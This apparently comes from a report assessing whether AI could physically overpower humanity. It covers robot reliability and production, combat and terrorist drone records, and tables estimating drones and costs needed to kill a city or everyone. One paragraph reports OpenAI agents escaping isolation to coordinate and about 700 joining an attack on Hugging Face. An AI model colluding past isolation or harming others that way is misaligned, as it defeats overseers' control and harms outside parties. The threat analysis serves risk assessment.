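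*Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026), on the Polish site Chip.pl, noted that Xiaomi had not disclosed how often people intervened or how often the robot needed servicing. If each operation still takes the 76 seconds reported in March, a 98 per cent success rate means the robot fails about once an hour, while a person would fail about once every two hours. The difference is small in a staffed factory, where somebody can pick up the dropped nut, but an unstaffed factory would need another machine to do it.

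AgiBot, a robot maker in Shanghai, claims much higher reliability. In an early trial at a tablet factory in Nanchang, four of its robots checked 310 devices an hour for eight hours, with a success rate above 99.9 per cent, according to 24 Chasa's *Хуманоидни роботи вече работят в китайски завод за електроника*. In a longer run that the company broadcast live, its robots inspected products and moved materials for more than 64 hours over six days, completing over 60,000 tasks with a success rate of 99.99 per cent, according to Lebanon24's *روبوتات صينية تنفّذ عشرات آلاف المهام داخل مصنع*. That is about six failures, or one every 10 or 11 hours for the whole group.

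AgiBot's 99.99 per cent and *PAIR*'s zero are compatible because a factory can remove most of the variation that makes housework difficult. The product arrives in nearly the same place each time, and the robot repeats one short operation. In BMW's trial at its American plant in Spartanburg, a Figure robot worked for more than 1,250 hours over eleven months and loaded 90,000 metal parts, always doing the same job. The Czech site Centrum.cz reports in *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* that humanoid robots slow down or stop if a part or its position changes.

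BMW's robot averaged less than four hours of work a day over the eleven months. Battery life cannot be inferred from this figure, because the schedule may have depended on the factory's needs. Centrum.cz lists battery life and cooling among the unsolved technical problems. Batteries would be a minor problem for an AI with plenty of robots and chargers, because it could rotate the robots. Wear would be more serious, and a trial of several months with human servicing cannot show how robots would manage without people to service them.

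Aitu, a Chinese company that makes robots for handling fabric, says its machines correctly separate pieces of one type of cloth 97 per cent of the time. But Lou Lingtong, who runs Aitu, told China's state news agency, Xinhua, that humanoid robots are "still unable to run an entire production flow without human involvement" (*China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor*, 2026). Lou sells these robots, so he has little reason to understate what they can do.

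### Robots that build robots

The factory pilots above involved cars, tablets and clothes, not other humanoids. But Fanuc, a Japanese manufacturer, has long used conventional industrial robot arms to help make more arms, and reportedly runs some lines for weeks without workers. People still design, supply and repair those lines, and the arms contain motors and chips from other factories. Automating final assembly would therefore leave most of the supply chain dependent on people.

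A machine economy might not need many humanoids. Conventional robots work best when engineers build the whole production line around them, and car companies want humanoids largely because rebuilding existing plants is expensive. An AI that controlled the world for decades could rebuild the plants. It would then need fewer robots with human-like hands, but the rebuilding would take a lot of labour, and unusual repairs would still be needed.

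Production is also very small compared with what an AI would need. Lebanon24 cites a Morgan Stanley study that put sales of humanoid robots at no more than 12,000 last year. At that rate, making the 36 million general-purpose robots in the rough estimate given earlier would take 3,000 years. If production doubled every year, it would take less than twelve. If each robot lasted five years, the factories would also have to replace 7.2 million a year, 600 times the sales figure, without human workers.

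### Could the gap close quickly?

Vermeer and colleagues argue that progress could be fast because a robot's abilities depend heavily on software. Language and image models improved greatly as developers made them larger and trained them on more data, and the same might happen with models for robots. Better software could then improve all the robots that companies and households already own. They concede that many technical problems remain and that experts disagree about when to expect artificial general intelligence, but they still think a generally capable robot could plausibly arrive in the near future.

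*PAIR* gives this argument some support. A human operator completed the training version of every task, so the models' failures were largely failures of control. General AI models have also become surprisingly useful for controlling robots. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, averaged 22.5 per cent on a robot benchmark called RoboDojo without any training for its tasks. The score is low, but it was 3.1 percentage points above that of the best publicly listed robot model, which did better than Astra on precise and long tasks.

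Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, found a larger advantage in the latest BEHAVIOR Challenge. On 14 chores, Astra averaged 0.639, where 1 means completing everything, against 0.108 for the team's own robot model. The comparison exaggerates Astra's general lead, because the team chose chores on which it had done better in trials and it had practised beforehand. It is still striking that a general-purpose model could be so much better than a specialised one at any physical task, even in a simulator. The team's full entry, which used Astra for some chores, completed 27.3 per cent of attempts and finished ninth.

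AI agents may also cooperate without permission. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. All of this happened in software, not through robots.

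Engineers have good reason to doubt that better planning will soon produce capable robot workers. The Chinese robotics company Galbot tested Astra on several kinds of robot task in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). Astra followed navigation instructions successfully 92 per cent of the time. It did much worse at coordinating a robot's fingers around an object, and Galbot's team concluded that there was a "gap between useful task decisions and reliable physical control". A model can correctly select a bolt to tighten but fail to detect that it has crossed the thread. Galbot did not claim that the gap would be permanent.

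The disagreement depends on what would improve physical control. If larger models and more recordings are enough, robots that people already own could become much more capable within months. If robots also need better hands, touch sensors and long practice with real objects, progress would depend on building and replacing machines, which takes longer and is easier to see. The BEHAVIOR results suggest that progress could be fast, at least in simulation. On the 50 chores common to both contests, the 2025 winner scored 0.26. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports a score of 0.58 on the same chores a year later, but the rules and training differed. Simulated robots also do not wear out, so the contest cannot measure how long real ones would keep working without human repairs.

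## The record of drones and autonomous weapons in war

Combat is the best test of how well armed drones work because, unlike in a simulator, the machines wear out and an enemy tries to destroy them. However, armies control most of the information about it. Journalists have described Libya in 2020 as the first place where an autonomous weapon hunted people, and Gaza in 2021 as the first place where a drone swarm was used. The war in Ukraine has produced far more evidence than either, but nearly all of it is about drones that people steer.

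### Libya, 2020

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition. Turkey sent it to Libya's internationally recognised government, which was fighting troops loyal to Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, wrote that uncrewed aircraft or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. It said the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to their operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

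The claim that a robot hunted people in Libya rests on this passage, which leaves most of the important facts open. The word "or" means that remotely piloted aircraft may have made every attack. Even a drone that could attack without a data link to its operator may never have needed to. The panel gave no date for a Kargu-2 strike there, named no victim and reported no death. The "significant casualties" in its next paragraph were air-defence systems that Haftar's side had lost. An article from The Verge, which the Red Cross reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, mistook them for losses among his troops. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal commentary from West Point's Lieber Institute, notes that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone.

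STM, which makes the Kargu-2, denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021). STM had good reason to deny it, because it was accused of supplying the first killer robot. The Verge reported that an operator can fly the drone by hand or let it steer itself. Even wreckage would therefore not show whether a person or the drone chose the target, and for now nobody outside the armies involved knows.

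The panel also listed a Harpy among the weapons delivered to the government's side. The Harpy is a much clearer example of an autonomous weapon than the Kargu-2, but it targets radars, and the listing shows only that it was delivered. Libya is decent evidence that governments will send such weapons into a war, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how many people they can kill.

### Gaza, 2021

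Israel used linked drones during its 11-day war with Hamas in May 2021. The drones communicated with one another, found targets and directed air strikes, according to *In apparent world first, IDF deployed drone swarms in Gaza fighting* (2021), a Times of Israel report copied on the blog Israel Ayer y Hoy. According to TurDef's *Israel Uses AI-Controlled Drone Swarms in Combat*, much of the public account comes from "Major M.", the unit's commander, who spoke to the Israeli site Walla. He is not a neutral witness, because he was describing his own unit's new equipment.

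Later articles disagree about what the drones did. Eshel (2021), in *IDF Debuts Drone Swarms to Seek and Attack Hidden Targets*, wrote that they gathered intelligence, found targets and made precise attacks. RealClearDefense's *Swarm Talk* describes a true swarm whose members made collective decisions and says that it struck "dozens" of targets together with other munitions, but also says that not much is known. Some of the articles mainly repeat others, so the number of articles does not show how much evidence there is. The Jerusalem Post's *Drone swarms are coming to the Middle East*, for example, quotes a science blog and refers to a widely quoted New Scientist report.

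The evidence of human control is clearer for Israel's drone swarm than for the drones in Libya, though it is still second-hand. ForkLog's *Israel deploys the world's first AI-guided drone swarm in real combat*, which relies on New Scientist, reports that a person directed the swarm. If so, it was probably not an autonomous weapon. Israel did need fewer pilots, which is relevant to the argument that autonomy would let a few people launch a very large attack.

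### Who chooses the target in Ukraine

First-person-view drones, or FPVs, kill more people at the Ukrainian front than any other weapon. They are small aircraft that carry explosives and send their pilots live video. Ukraine pioneered the use of racing drones for such attacks and Russia quickly copied it, according to CNAS, an American defence think tank. *Deadly drones* (2025), a report by the UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine (HRMMU), describes short-range drones as remote-controlled, and most have cameras. The monitors also worked out where more than 100 videos from Russian FPVs were filmed in the Kherson region, to study what the pilots, who chose the targets themselves, could see and whom they attacked.

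Some FPV drones have final-approach guidance, which soldiers call "pixel lock", but the pilot still chooses the target. Long-range drones usually fly to a place a person picked in advance.

Other weapons are closer to the boundary. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), a study for the London think tank RUSI, describes pilotless "powered bombs", some of which home in on radio or radar signals from their target. If a crew sends one after a jammer it has already located, a person has chosen the target, but a bomb sent to search an area for any jammer works much like a Harpy. Watling's description fits both uses. Ukrainian units told him that powered bombs in general had a low success rate and were easy to intercept.

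Watling's fieldwork ended in August 2025, and drone software changes quickly, so autonomy may have become more common since. But his interviews suggest that Ukraine's huge casualty figures mainly reflect what pilots can do, so they are weaker evidence about machines that choose their own targets.

### Casualties and crews

Latvia's intelligence service estimated in January 2026 that drones caused 70 to 80 per cent of deaths and injuries in the war in Ukraine, according to hirado.hu's *Ukrajnai háború* (2026). Ukraine's General Staff counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or permanently out of action in September 2026 and attributed 32,739 of them, or 71 per cent, to drones, according to Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026).

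Dagens' *Even Russia now seems to acknowledge* (2026) puts the share for March much higher, at 96 per cent. Yet the ministry's monthly list, published in *302,000 Russian troops have been killed or wounded by Defense Forces drones* (2026) on the Ukrainian site Censor.NET, gives 33,989 drone casualties for March, only slightly more than for September. If 96 per cent were right, all other weapons together would have caused about 1,400 casualties in March, compared with 13,500 in September. More likely, the two percentages use different totals.

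Ukraine has an interest in these numbers because it wants to show its allies that its drones work, and its units earn points for confirmed hits, which they exchange for equipment. Officials check the videos, but drones film their own hits, unlike shells, which probably inflates the drones' share. Video can also make damage look worse than it is. Watling reports that Ukrainian analysts thought drones had destroyed only about half as many Russian guns as public claims suggested. A share of about 70 per cent is still plausible because Latvia's estimate is close, although Latvia supports Ukraine and may have used Ukrainian data.

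Ukraine recorded 819,737 drone hits in 2025, and fewer than a third of them, nearly 240,000, were against personnel, according to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026). The headline figure is drones' share of all targets destroyed, including vehicles and equipment, so it does not measure casualties.

Drones have not removed the need for people. Watling found that FPV pilots must stay still while flying and need a connection with almost no delay, and that a surveillance team's equipment can weigh 1.5 tonnes. Kasapoglu, in *Ukraine's Drone War*, writes that unmanned systems let Ukraine get more combat power from its soldiers but do not replace them. According to the headline of Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем*, Ukraine's drone branch accounts for 35 per cent of hits on enemy targets with 2.5 per cent of the army's personnel. That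 would make its members 14 times as productive as the average. The comparison leaves out factory workers and everyone who supplies and protects the crews, and the branch's share excludes hits by drone pilots in ordinary brigades.

The number of pilots needed depends on how quickly an attacker wants to finish. A pilot who flew one 15-minute mission after another for eight hours could use up 32 drones. At the 25 per cent success rate assumed earlier, killing 100,000 people would take 400,000 drones, or 12,500 pilots for one day. Real crews would need longer, because they have to prepare each drone. An army could find that many pilots, but a terrorist group could not. Dagens reported a Russian blogger's claim that Ukraine had used 300 to 400 drones at once in one operation, which would have required several hundred pilots if each drone had its own.

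### Civilians

Short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 in Ukraine from the start of the full-scale invasion in February 2022 to April 2025, according to UN figures reported in Global Issues' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). Russian forces caused 89 per cent of these casualties, in territory that Ukraine controlled. The totals are minimums because UN monitors count only the casualties they can verify, which may be harder to do in occupied areas.

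The civilian death toll from short-range drones in Ukraine has risen sharply. UN in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — February 2026* (2026) attributes 52 deaths to them that month, and the monitors' later reports give 66 for March, 64 for May and 89 for June. Meduza's *437 civilians dead, 2,610 hurt* (2026) reports that the drones killed 111 civilians and injured 710 in July, their highest monthly toll of the war to that point. Deaths in those five months total 382, almost as many as in the first three years and two months of the war. Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026) explains that FPVs can now reach cars, yards and the roads between towns.

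In October 2026, short-range drones killed or injured roughly 450 civilians in Ukraine, 19 per cent of that month's civilian casualties, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *At least 372 civilians killed in Russian attacks on Ukraine in Oct* (2026). Long-range missiles and drones caused more than half. The UN counts these two weapons together, so its figures do not show how many people long-range drones alone killed. All weapons together killed at least 2,957 civilians in the first ten months of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *UN* (2026).

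Drones have been deadlier for civilians in Sudan. PBS's *Drone strikes have killed more than 1,000 civilians in Sudan this year* attributes the figure in its title to the UN rights chief and describes a strike on a cemetery and a petrol station that killed at least 15 people. A drone with a large bomb can kill many more people in one hit than an FPV. But in both wars, the toll over months has been in the hundreds or low thousands, far below a global catastrophe.

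### How many drones hit

*Engines of war* cites a RUSI estimate that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones fail to reach their targets, depending on the pilot's skill and the target's location. A success rate of 20 to 40 per cent is therefore reasonable for short-range drones, if reaching the target counts as success. RUSI generally supports Ukraine's defence, but it also warns NATO against relying too heavily on drones, so it may emphasise their failures.

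Long-range drones do worse against good defences. RUSI found that about 10 per cent reach their targets once an attack has overwhelmed or broken through Russian air defences, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Analysts quoted by the Associated Press in summer 2026 gave a figure below 10 per cent for Ukrainian missiles and drones together, according to Ракурс's *Меньше 10% украинских БпЛА могут пробить российскую оборону, пишет AP* (2026).

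Russia had a similar experience in an overnight attack in early June 2026, when it launched 656 long-range drones and 73 missiles. Only 33 of the drones (5 per cent) hit anything, compared with 33 of the missiles (45 per cent), according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Civilian casualty figures in 2026 are approximately 20% higher* (2026). The Ukrainian Air Force supplied the launch figures and has reason to make its defences look good. Authorities reported at least 22 civilian deaths from the drones and missiles combined. Sirens sounded for most of the night, and many people took shelter.

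The headline of Радио Свобода's *86% БпЛА долетают до цели. Цели украинской кампании middle strikes* gives a far higher figure, with 86 per cent of drones in Ukraine's medium-range campaign reaching their targets. The journalists were reporting on an operation by a Ukrainian drone unit, so the figure may be the unit's own. It may still be roughly right for places with thin defences, in which case it would be a better guide to an attack on an unprepared town than the figures for well-defended targets.

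Success rates also change over time. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* reports that the success rate of the FP-1, a Ukrainian long-range drone, may be recovering after a long and steep decline. The claim comes from the drone's manufacturer, which would benefit if buyers believed it.

### Defences and how attackers answered them

A jammer drowns out the radio signal between a pilot and a drone. Watling says jamming can keep radio-controlled FPV drones out of part of the battlefield, but it also interferes with the defender's own drones and radios, so units have to coordinate when they use it.

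Both armies now fly some drones by fibre-optic cable instead of radio. The cable unwinds behind the drone and carries the video and commands. Jamming has no effect on the cable, but the drone has to carry it, and the pilot has to stay within a cable's length of the drone. The enemy can still find the pilot. Watling reports that attacks on drone crews have pushed pilots back from the front, so most FPV kills happen within three kilometres of Ukraine's forward positions.

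The other answer was to put guidance on the drone, so that it could finish its attack after losing the pilot's signal. Engineers had high hopes for this, but one experienced Ukrainian commander told Watling that "my pilots would never use pixel lock if they can maintain the video feed". He said it massively reduced effectiveness except against certain targets. It helps against air-defence systems, other drones and jamming antennas, which have fairly regular outlines. This is the judgement of experienced operators, not a measured hit rate, so there is no good basis for adding a fixed number of percentage points to the hit rate of a guided drone. The judgement is still discouraging for anyone designing a slaughterbot, which would have to follow a moving person, although a person in an open square would be an easier target than a soldier under a tree.

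Nets, metal bars and padding work against drones with or without a radio link, because they can catch a drone or make its charge explode too far from the target. RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'* reports that nets are now everywhere on the Russian side, and that Russian infantry learn to shoot at drones before they reach the front. Watling says FPV drones are comparatively easy to shoot down, and that a suitably modified armoured vehicle can survive 10 to 15 hits with repairable damage.

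Defenders also use drones to destroy drones. Ukraine counted 32,000 hits on Russian drones in 2025, about 4 per cent of all the hits it counted that year. An interceptor drone can be much cheaper than an air-defence missile, so a defender can afford more of them, but someone must detect the attack first.

Watling says forces can easily protect a position from FPVs, but drones still cause most of the casualties, largely because soldiers cannot stay in a protected position forever. They need food, ammunition and replacements, and drones attack the roads. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* describes Russian FPVs doing this systematically along the entire front from early 2025. Survivors hiding from a killer AI would have the same problem once their food ran out.

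Neither drones nor defences against them have gained a lasting advantage. European Security & Defence's *Beyond the drone line* (2025) describes both armies moving from crude improvisations to more advanced technology. Drones have extended the dangerous zone around the front to about 20 kilometres and made tanks a rare sight there. Defenders have kept the share of successful drones low, but armies have launched more drones, so total harm has stayed high. Ukraine's monthly count of drone casualties ranged from about 26,000 to 34,000 from January to September 2026, without a clear trend. Latvian intelligence concluded that drones make a strategic breakthrough less likely for either side, because they make advancing so dangerous.

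Drones have clearly made civilians near the front easier to attack. A family driving between two villages has no jammer, and towns cannot put a net over every road. Most cities far from any war have even less protection because they lack the warning systems and experienced crews that defend Kyiv.

### What the record does to the estimates

The earlier formula for the number of drones an attack needs uses Aguirre's assumption that half of all drones kill somebody. The success rates from Ukraine can replace that assumption, but a drone that reaches its target does not always kill. Of the 821 civilians whom short-range drones killed or injured in July, 111 (13.5 per cent) died. The fourth row of the table applies this share to a 25 per cent success rate and assumes that each successful drone hits one person. The last row divides all 22 deaths in the June attack by the 656 drones, which overstates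 the deaths per drone because missiles must have caused some of them.

| Evidence used | Deaths per drone launched | Drones to kill 100,000 | Drones to kill 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of FPVs reach a target, and each kills one person | 0.4 | 250,000 | 20.5 billion |
| 20% of FPVs reach a target, and each kills one person | 0.2 | 500,000 | 41 billion |
| 10% of long-range drones get through, and each kills one person | 0.1 | 1 million | 82 billion |
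| 25% of drones hit somebody, and 13.5% of those people die | 0.034 | 3 million | 240 billion |
| Overnight attack on Ukraine, June 2026 | 0.034 | 3 million | 240 billion |

The agreement between the last two rows is a coincidence. Even the first row requires more drones than Aguirre's figure of 200,000 for a city. If each drone costs $1,000 and delivery doubles that, the city attack would cost between $500 million and $6 billion. A state that already builds millions of drones a year could attempt it, but a terrorist group could not. Killing everyone would cost between $41 trillion and $480 trillion, and the higher figure is about 160 years of world military spending. Long-range drones cost far more than $1,000 each, so these estimates are too low for the rows based on long-range drones.

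These rates could be too low or too high for an attack on a city. Soldiers near a front wear armour, watch the sky and work beside jammers, so an attack on an unprepared crowd would probably succeed more often. Russia also aims many long-range drones at power stations and factories, so deaths per drone would rise if it aimed only at people. But most city residents would be indoors, and an attacker who had to strike for several days would lose the advantage of surprise.

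Killing everyone with drones would be much easier along the front in Ukraine than in most of the world, yet people still live and fight there. The two armies have the world's greatest experience of drone warfare, and they use millions of drones a year in this zone, with crews to supply and repair them. If the dangerous zone reaches 20 kilometres on each side of the front, which is about 1,200 kilometres long, it covers some 48,000 square kilometres. The land outside Antarctica is about 2,800 times as large. FPV drones also stop working in bad weather, which would give people elsewhere time to move or find food.

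Past weapons are nevertheless a poor guide to the limits of future ones. The 2019 forecast from Jane's, if read as an upper limit, would have ruled out the small drones that now cause most of the casualties in Ukraine. Software that could reliably find people without a pilot would make the crew figures obsolete and might raise the success rate considerably. It would do much less to extend a small drone's range or reduce its need for human repair.

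## Attacks by terrorists and other armed groups: predictions and record

Software that replaced drone pilots would matter more to a small terrorist cell than to an army. The film *Slaughterbots*, released in November 2017, took this idea to an extreme, and within weeks specialists were arguing in print about whether anything like it could happen.

### The argument over the film

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons at the think tank CNAS, wrote the best-known criticism for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. In the opening, which appears in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he says the film works well as propaganda but "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. He did not dispute the technology. He thought terrorists could already get what they needed for a crude version, and that governments could do nothing about it. His objection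 was to the scale of the killing, which he said depended on four assumptions. Mind Matters (2018) quotes his list:

- Governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones and use them as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against the drones exists.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre considered these questionable at best, and some of them "completely fanciful". He thought that something as simple as a net could stop drones this small, and that people would soon put nets up if an enemy country built hundreds of thousands of drones. He wrote that weapons spread in war zones, but that the anti-tank missiles common in Syria are not common in New York. On coordination, he found it fairly realistic that two men could release about 50 drones from a van, as they do in the film. But he pointed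 out that the film's simultaneous attacks kill 8,300 people, which would take more than 160 such vans even if every drone killed somebody.

Stuart Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, who all had ties to the Future of Life Institute, replied in the same magazine. They pointed to the Switchblade, an American anti-personnel drone with a wingspan of 0.6 metres, which factories were already mass-producing, according to *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018). This answers only half of Scharre's point, because a soldier watches the Switchblade's video and picks the target, and armies buy it to fight other soldiers, not to massacre civilians.

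They had a better argument about scale. If a few people could launch "essentially unlimited numbers" of autonomous weapons, a large attack would no longer need a large organisation, because software would do most of the coordinating. But the attackers would still have to buy, store and move the drones without anyone noticing, and Scharre's 160 vans give a fair idea of the work involved.

Aguirre argued in 2020 that soft targets would stay exposed and that states' weapons could reach armed groups. Scharre replied in IEEE Spectrum that he was still unconvinced. Both sides expected terrorists to use drones, but they disagreed about whether such attacks could kill thousands, and therefore about what a treaty could achieve. A treaty might prevent most of the danger from mass-produced weapons but will do little about home-made ones.

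### What experts predicted

In 2008, Noel Sharkey warned that robots might soon replace suicide bombers. He also said making autonomous robot weapons "wouldn't require a lot of skill", according to *Killer military robots pose latest threat to humanity*.

He repeated part of this warning to the House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence on 28 November 2017. UK Parliament's *What are the dangers of artificial intelligence?* also lists Alvin Wilby, vice-president for research at the French defence company Thales, as a witness. Wilby told the committee that terrorists and rogue states would get lethal AI "in the very near future", according to BBC's *Terrorists 'certain' to get killer robots, says defence giant*. He thought swarms of small drones needed no further invention, only time and scale, and called their arrival "an absolute certainty". Sharkey expected groups such as Islamic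 State to end up with "very bad copies" of military weapons, without the safeguards. He noted that Islamic State's drones still had human operators.

Wilby had a commercial interest in the subject. UK Parliament recorded that Thales got 55 per cent of its sales from the military, and the company also sold equipment for stopping drones. He also told the committee that a ban on autonomous weapons would be misguided and hard to enforce.

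### What armed groups have done

Håvard Haugstvedt of the University of Stavanger in Norway compiled the most useful dataset, published in *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (2024). It records 1,122 attacks with armed drones by non-state groups from 2006 to 2023. That averages 62 a year, but the attacks came in bursts. The Lebanese group Hezbollah launched three armed drones at Israel in 2006, and the next attack in the data came eight years later. The yearly number rose to a high in 2017, when Islamic State was defending Mosul and Raqqa, and passed that high in 2023. The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, made 431 of the attacks and Islamic State made 257.

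The real number of attacks is certainly higher than Haugstvedt's count, because he left out attacks whose date, place and target he could not verify. In War on the Rocks' *Drones of Mass Destruction*, Zachary Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek write that Islamic State mounted hundreds of drone attacks in a single month, which would be most of Haugstvedt's total for the group. Attacks that kill nobody are more likely to go unreported, so his data probably make drone attacks look deadlier than they are.

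**Islamic State** was the first group to arm ordinary commercial drones on a large scale. *On the Horizon*, a study published by West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, attributes this to cheap drones, a central organisation that standardised the weapons, front companies that bought parts, and territory where the group could experiment. The drones dropped small bombs, scouted for ground assaults, guided suicide car bombers through Mosul and filmed propaganda. Other groups copied these methods after 2018 with few changes.

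**The Russian bases in Syria.** On the night of 5 January 2018, drones attacked Russia's Hmeimim airbase and its naval base at Tartus. Russia's defence ministry counted 13 drones, ten at Hmeimim and three at Tartus, according to The Jordan Times' *Drone attack on Russian bases in Syria; no casualties* (2018). Some accounts wrongly give 31, probably by reversing the digits or by taking the number from the date of an earlier attack on Hmeimim, 31 December 2017.

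Even the figure of 13 drones is the ministry's own claim. The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights' *For the second time within a week* (2018) mentions only one drone at Hmeimim. Bellingcat's *The Poor Man's Air Force* (2018) reports the ministry's statement that its forces took control of six drones electronically and shot down the other seven. The ministry had good reason to publicize a success because, according to the Meir Amit Center's *A series of attacks against the Russian bases in Hmeymim and Tartus* (2018), the December attack had killed two soldiers.

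The ministry also published maps of pre-programmed routes that it claimed to have recovered from the drones. If the maps are genuine, people chose the targets in advance. A Russian general argued that the militants must have had substantial outside help, but DFRLab's *#PutinAtWar* found this questionable because all the parts were for sale online.

In August 2018, drones carrying explosives blew up near a military parade in Caracas where Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was speaking. Several soldiers were hurt, but Maduro was not. DIIS's *Non-state armed groups in the sky* calls the incident an apparent assassination attempt and treats large autonomous swarms as a future threat.

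**The Houthis and other allies of Iran.** Groups with ties to Iran account for 54 per cent of the attacks in Haugstvedt's data. The Houthis made every recorded attack on commercial ships and 88 per cent of those on civilian airports. They also launched the two largest drone attacks in the data, with 17 drones at a Saudi military base in June 2021 and 14 at ships in the Red Sea in December 2023. Defenders reportedly stopped all 31. In a smaller attack in January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan and injured more than 40. An Iranian-backed militia in Iraq claimed responsibility.

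On 7 October 2023, Hamas used small commercial drones to damage cameras and watchtowers along the Gaza border, which helped gunmen cross it. The gunmen killed most of the roughly 1,200 people who died in the attack.

**Africa.** Armed groups made nearly 60 drone attacks in Africa in 2025, almost three times as many as in 2024, according to ADF Magazine. JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, and the Azawad Liberation Front, which wants independence for northern Mali, carried out more than half of them. Counts vary widely. *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack* (Dass, 2025) found at least 17 armed attacks by JNIM since September 2023, while *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (The Guardian, 2026) gives more than 100 cases of "drone violence" in three years.

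The deadliest African case is also doubtful. Dass writes that Islamic State's Sahel branch used one-way attack drones against military positions at Eknewan in Niger in May 2025, and that the attack killed 64 soldiers. But *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack* (Serwat, 2026) describes unconfirmed reports of drones in the branch's January 2026 attack on the airport as the first reports of it using drones in Niger. Serwat's organisation, the conflict monitor ACLED, either missed the drones at Eknewan or did not accept that the branch had used them, so it is safer not to attribute the 64 deaths to drones.

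**Latin America.** Haugstvedt could verify only 22 attacks in Mexico, mostly in fights among drug cartels or between cartels and the authorities, although Mexican officials report many more. Attacks have risen much faster in Colombia. ACLED recorded one drone attack there in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The defence ministry counted 333 in 2025. Most were on police, soldiers and rival groups, but attacks affecting civilians also rose sharply.

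Worldwide, 469 non-state groups used drones in attacks at least once in the five years to 2025, and 58 of them did so for the first time in 2025, according to ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025). These attacks are probably also becoming less concentrated in the Middle East and North Africa. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) puts more than 90 per cent of non-state drone attacks in that region, which matches Haugstvedt's data to 2023 but looks too high for a year with 149 attacks in Colombia alone.

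These totals do not form a single trend because ACLED and Haugstvedt used different counting rules. ACLED counts several strikes on one place in one day as a single event and records strikes during a battle as part of that battle, as its *The war from the sky* (2025) explains.

No documented attack on people by an armed group involved a drone that chose its own target. The evidence is incomplete, because Haugstvedt did not record whether drones were autonomous and many drones leave only fragments. But the better-described attacks used drones that were flown by pilots or sent to fixed coordinates, and a group with a working autonomous weapon would have reason to boast about it.

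### Deaths per attack

Haugstvedt found death tolls for 623 of the attacks, which killed 494 people in total, or 0.79 per attack. Two attacks account for 200 of those deaths. The Houthis killed 111 soldiers at a Yemeni military compound in Marib in January 2020, and unidentified attackers killed at least 89 people at a military college in the Syrian city of Homs in October 2023. Haugstvedt says both attacks also used missiles. Without these two attacks, the average falls to 0.47.

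Defenders stopped 37 per cent of the attacks, but that is not the main reason for the low average. About 570 attacks reached their targets, and the recorded deaths still come to fewer than one for each of those. Most attacks used a single drone, so the average suggests somewhat less than half a death per drone. This is roughly in line with the short-range drones in Ukraine that reach their targets 20 to 40 per cent of the time.

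The table compares drones with other weapons. The middle four rows come from *Resilience of German clinics in amok and terrorist situations*, which counted attacks on medical buildings from 1970 to 2017. The last row uses Global Terrorism Index totals reported by HumanProgress.

| Weapon and attacks counted | Attacks | Deaths | Deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones, all targets, 2006–2023 | 623 | 494 | 0.79 |
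| Drones, without Marib and Homs | 621 | 294 | 0.47 |
| Guns, medical buildings | 82 | 106 | 1.3 |
| Bombs other than suicide and car bombs, medical buildings | 348 | 452 | 1.3 |
| Car bombs, medical buildings | 18 | 63 | 3.5 |
| Suicide bombs, medical buildings | 18 | 98 | 5.4 |
| All terrorist attacks, 2025 | 2,944 | 5,582 | 1.9 |

This comparison is rough because hospitals are full of people who cannot run, drone attackers aimed mostly at military targets, and 18 attacks are too few for a reliable average. Even so, suicide bombs killed about seven times as many people per attack as drones did, a large gap for the choice of target alone to explain.

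People caught in a drone attack are also fairly likely to survive. Haugstvedt recorded 868 injuries, so there were 0.57 deaths for every person wounded. *Trends and characteristics of terrorist attacks using edged weapons over five decades* reports a ratio of 2.45 for knives, although most knife attacks kill or wound only one or two people.

The worst attacks matter more than averages for judging the danger of mass killing. A man driving a lorry killed 86 people in Nice in 2016. A truck bomb in Mogadishu killed more than 500 in 2017, and four gunmen killed more than 140 at a concert hall near Moscow in 2024. The nearest equivalents with drones are the attacks in Marib and Homs.

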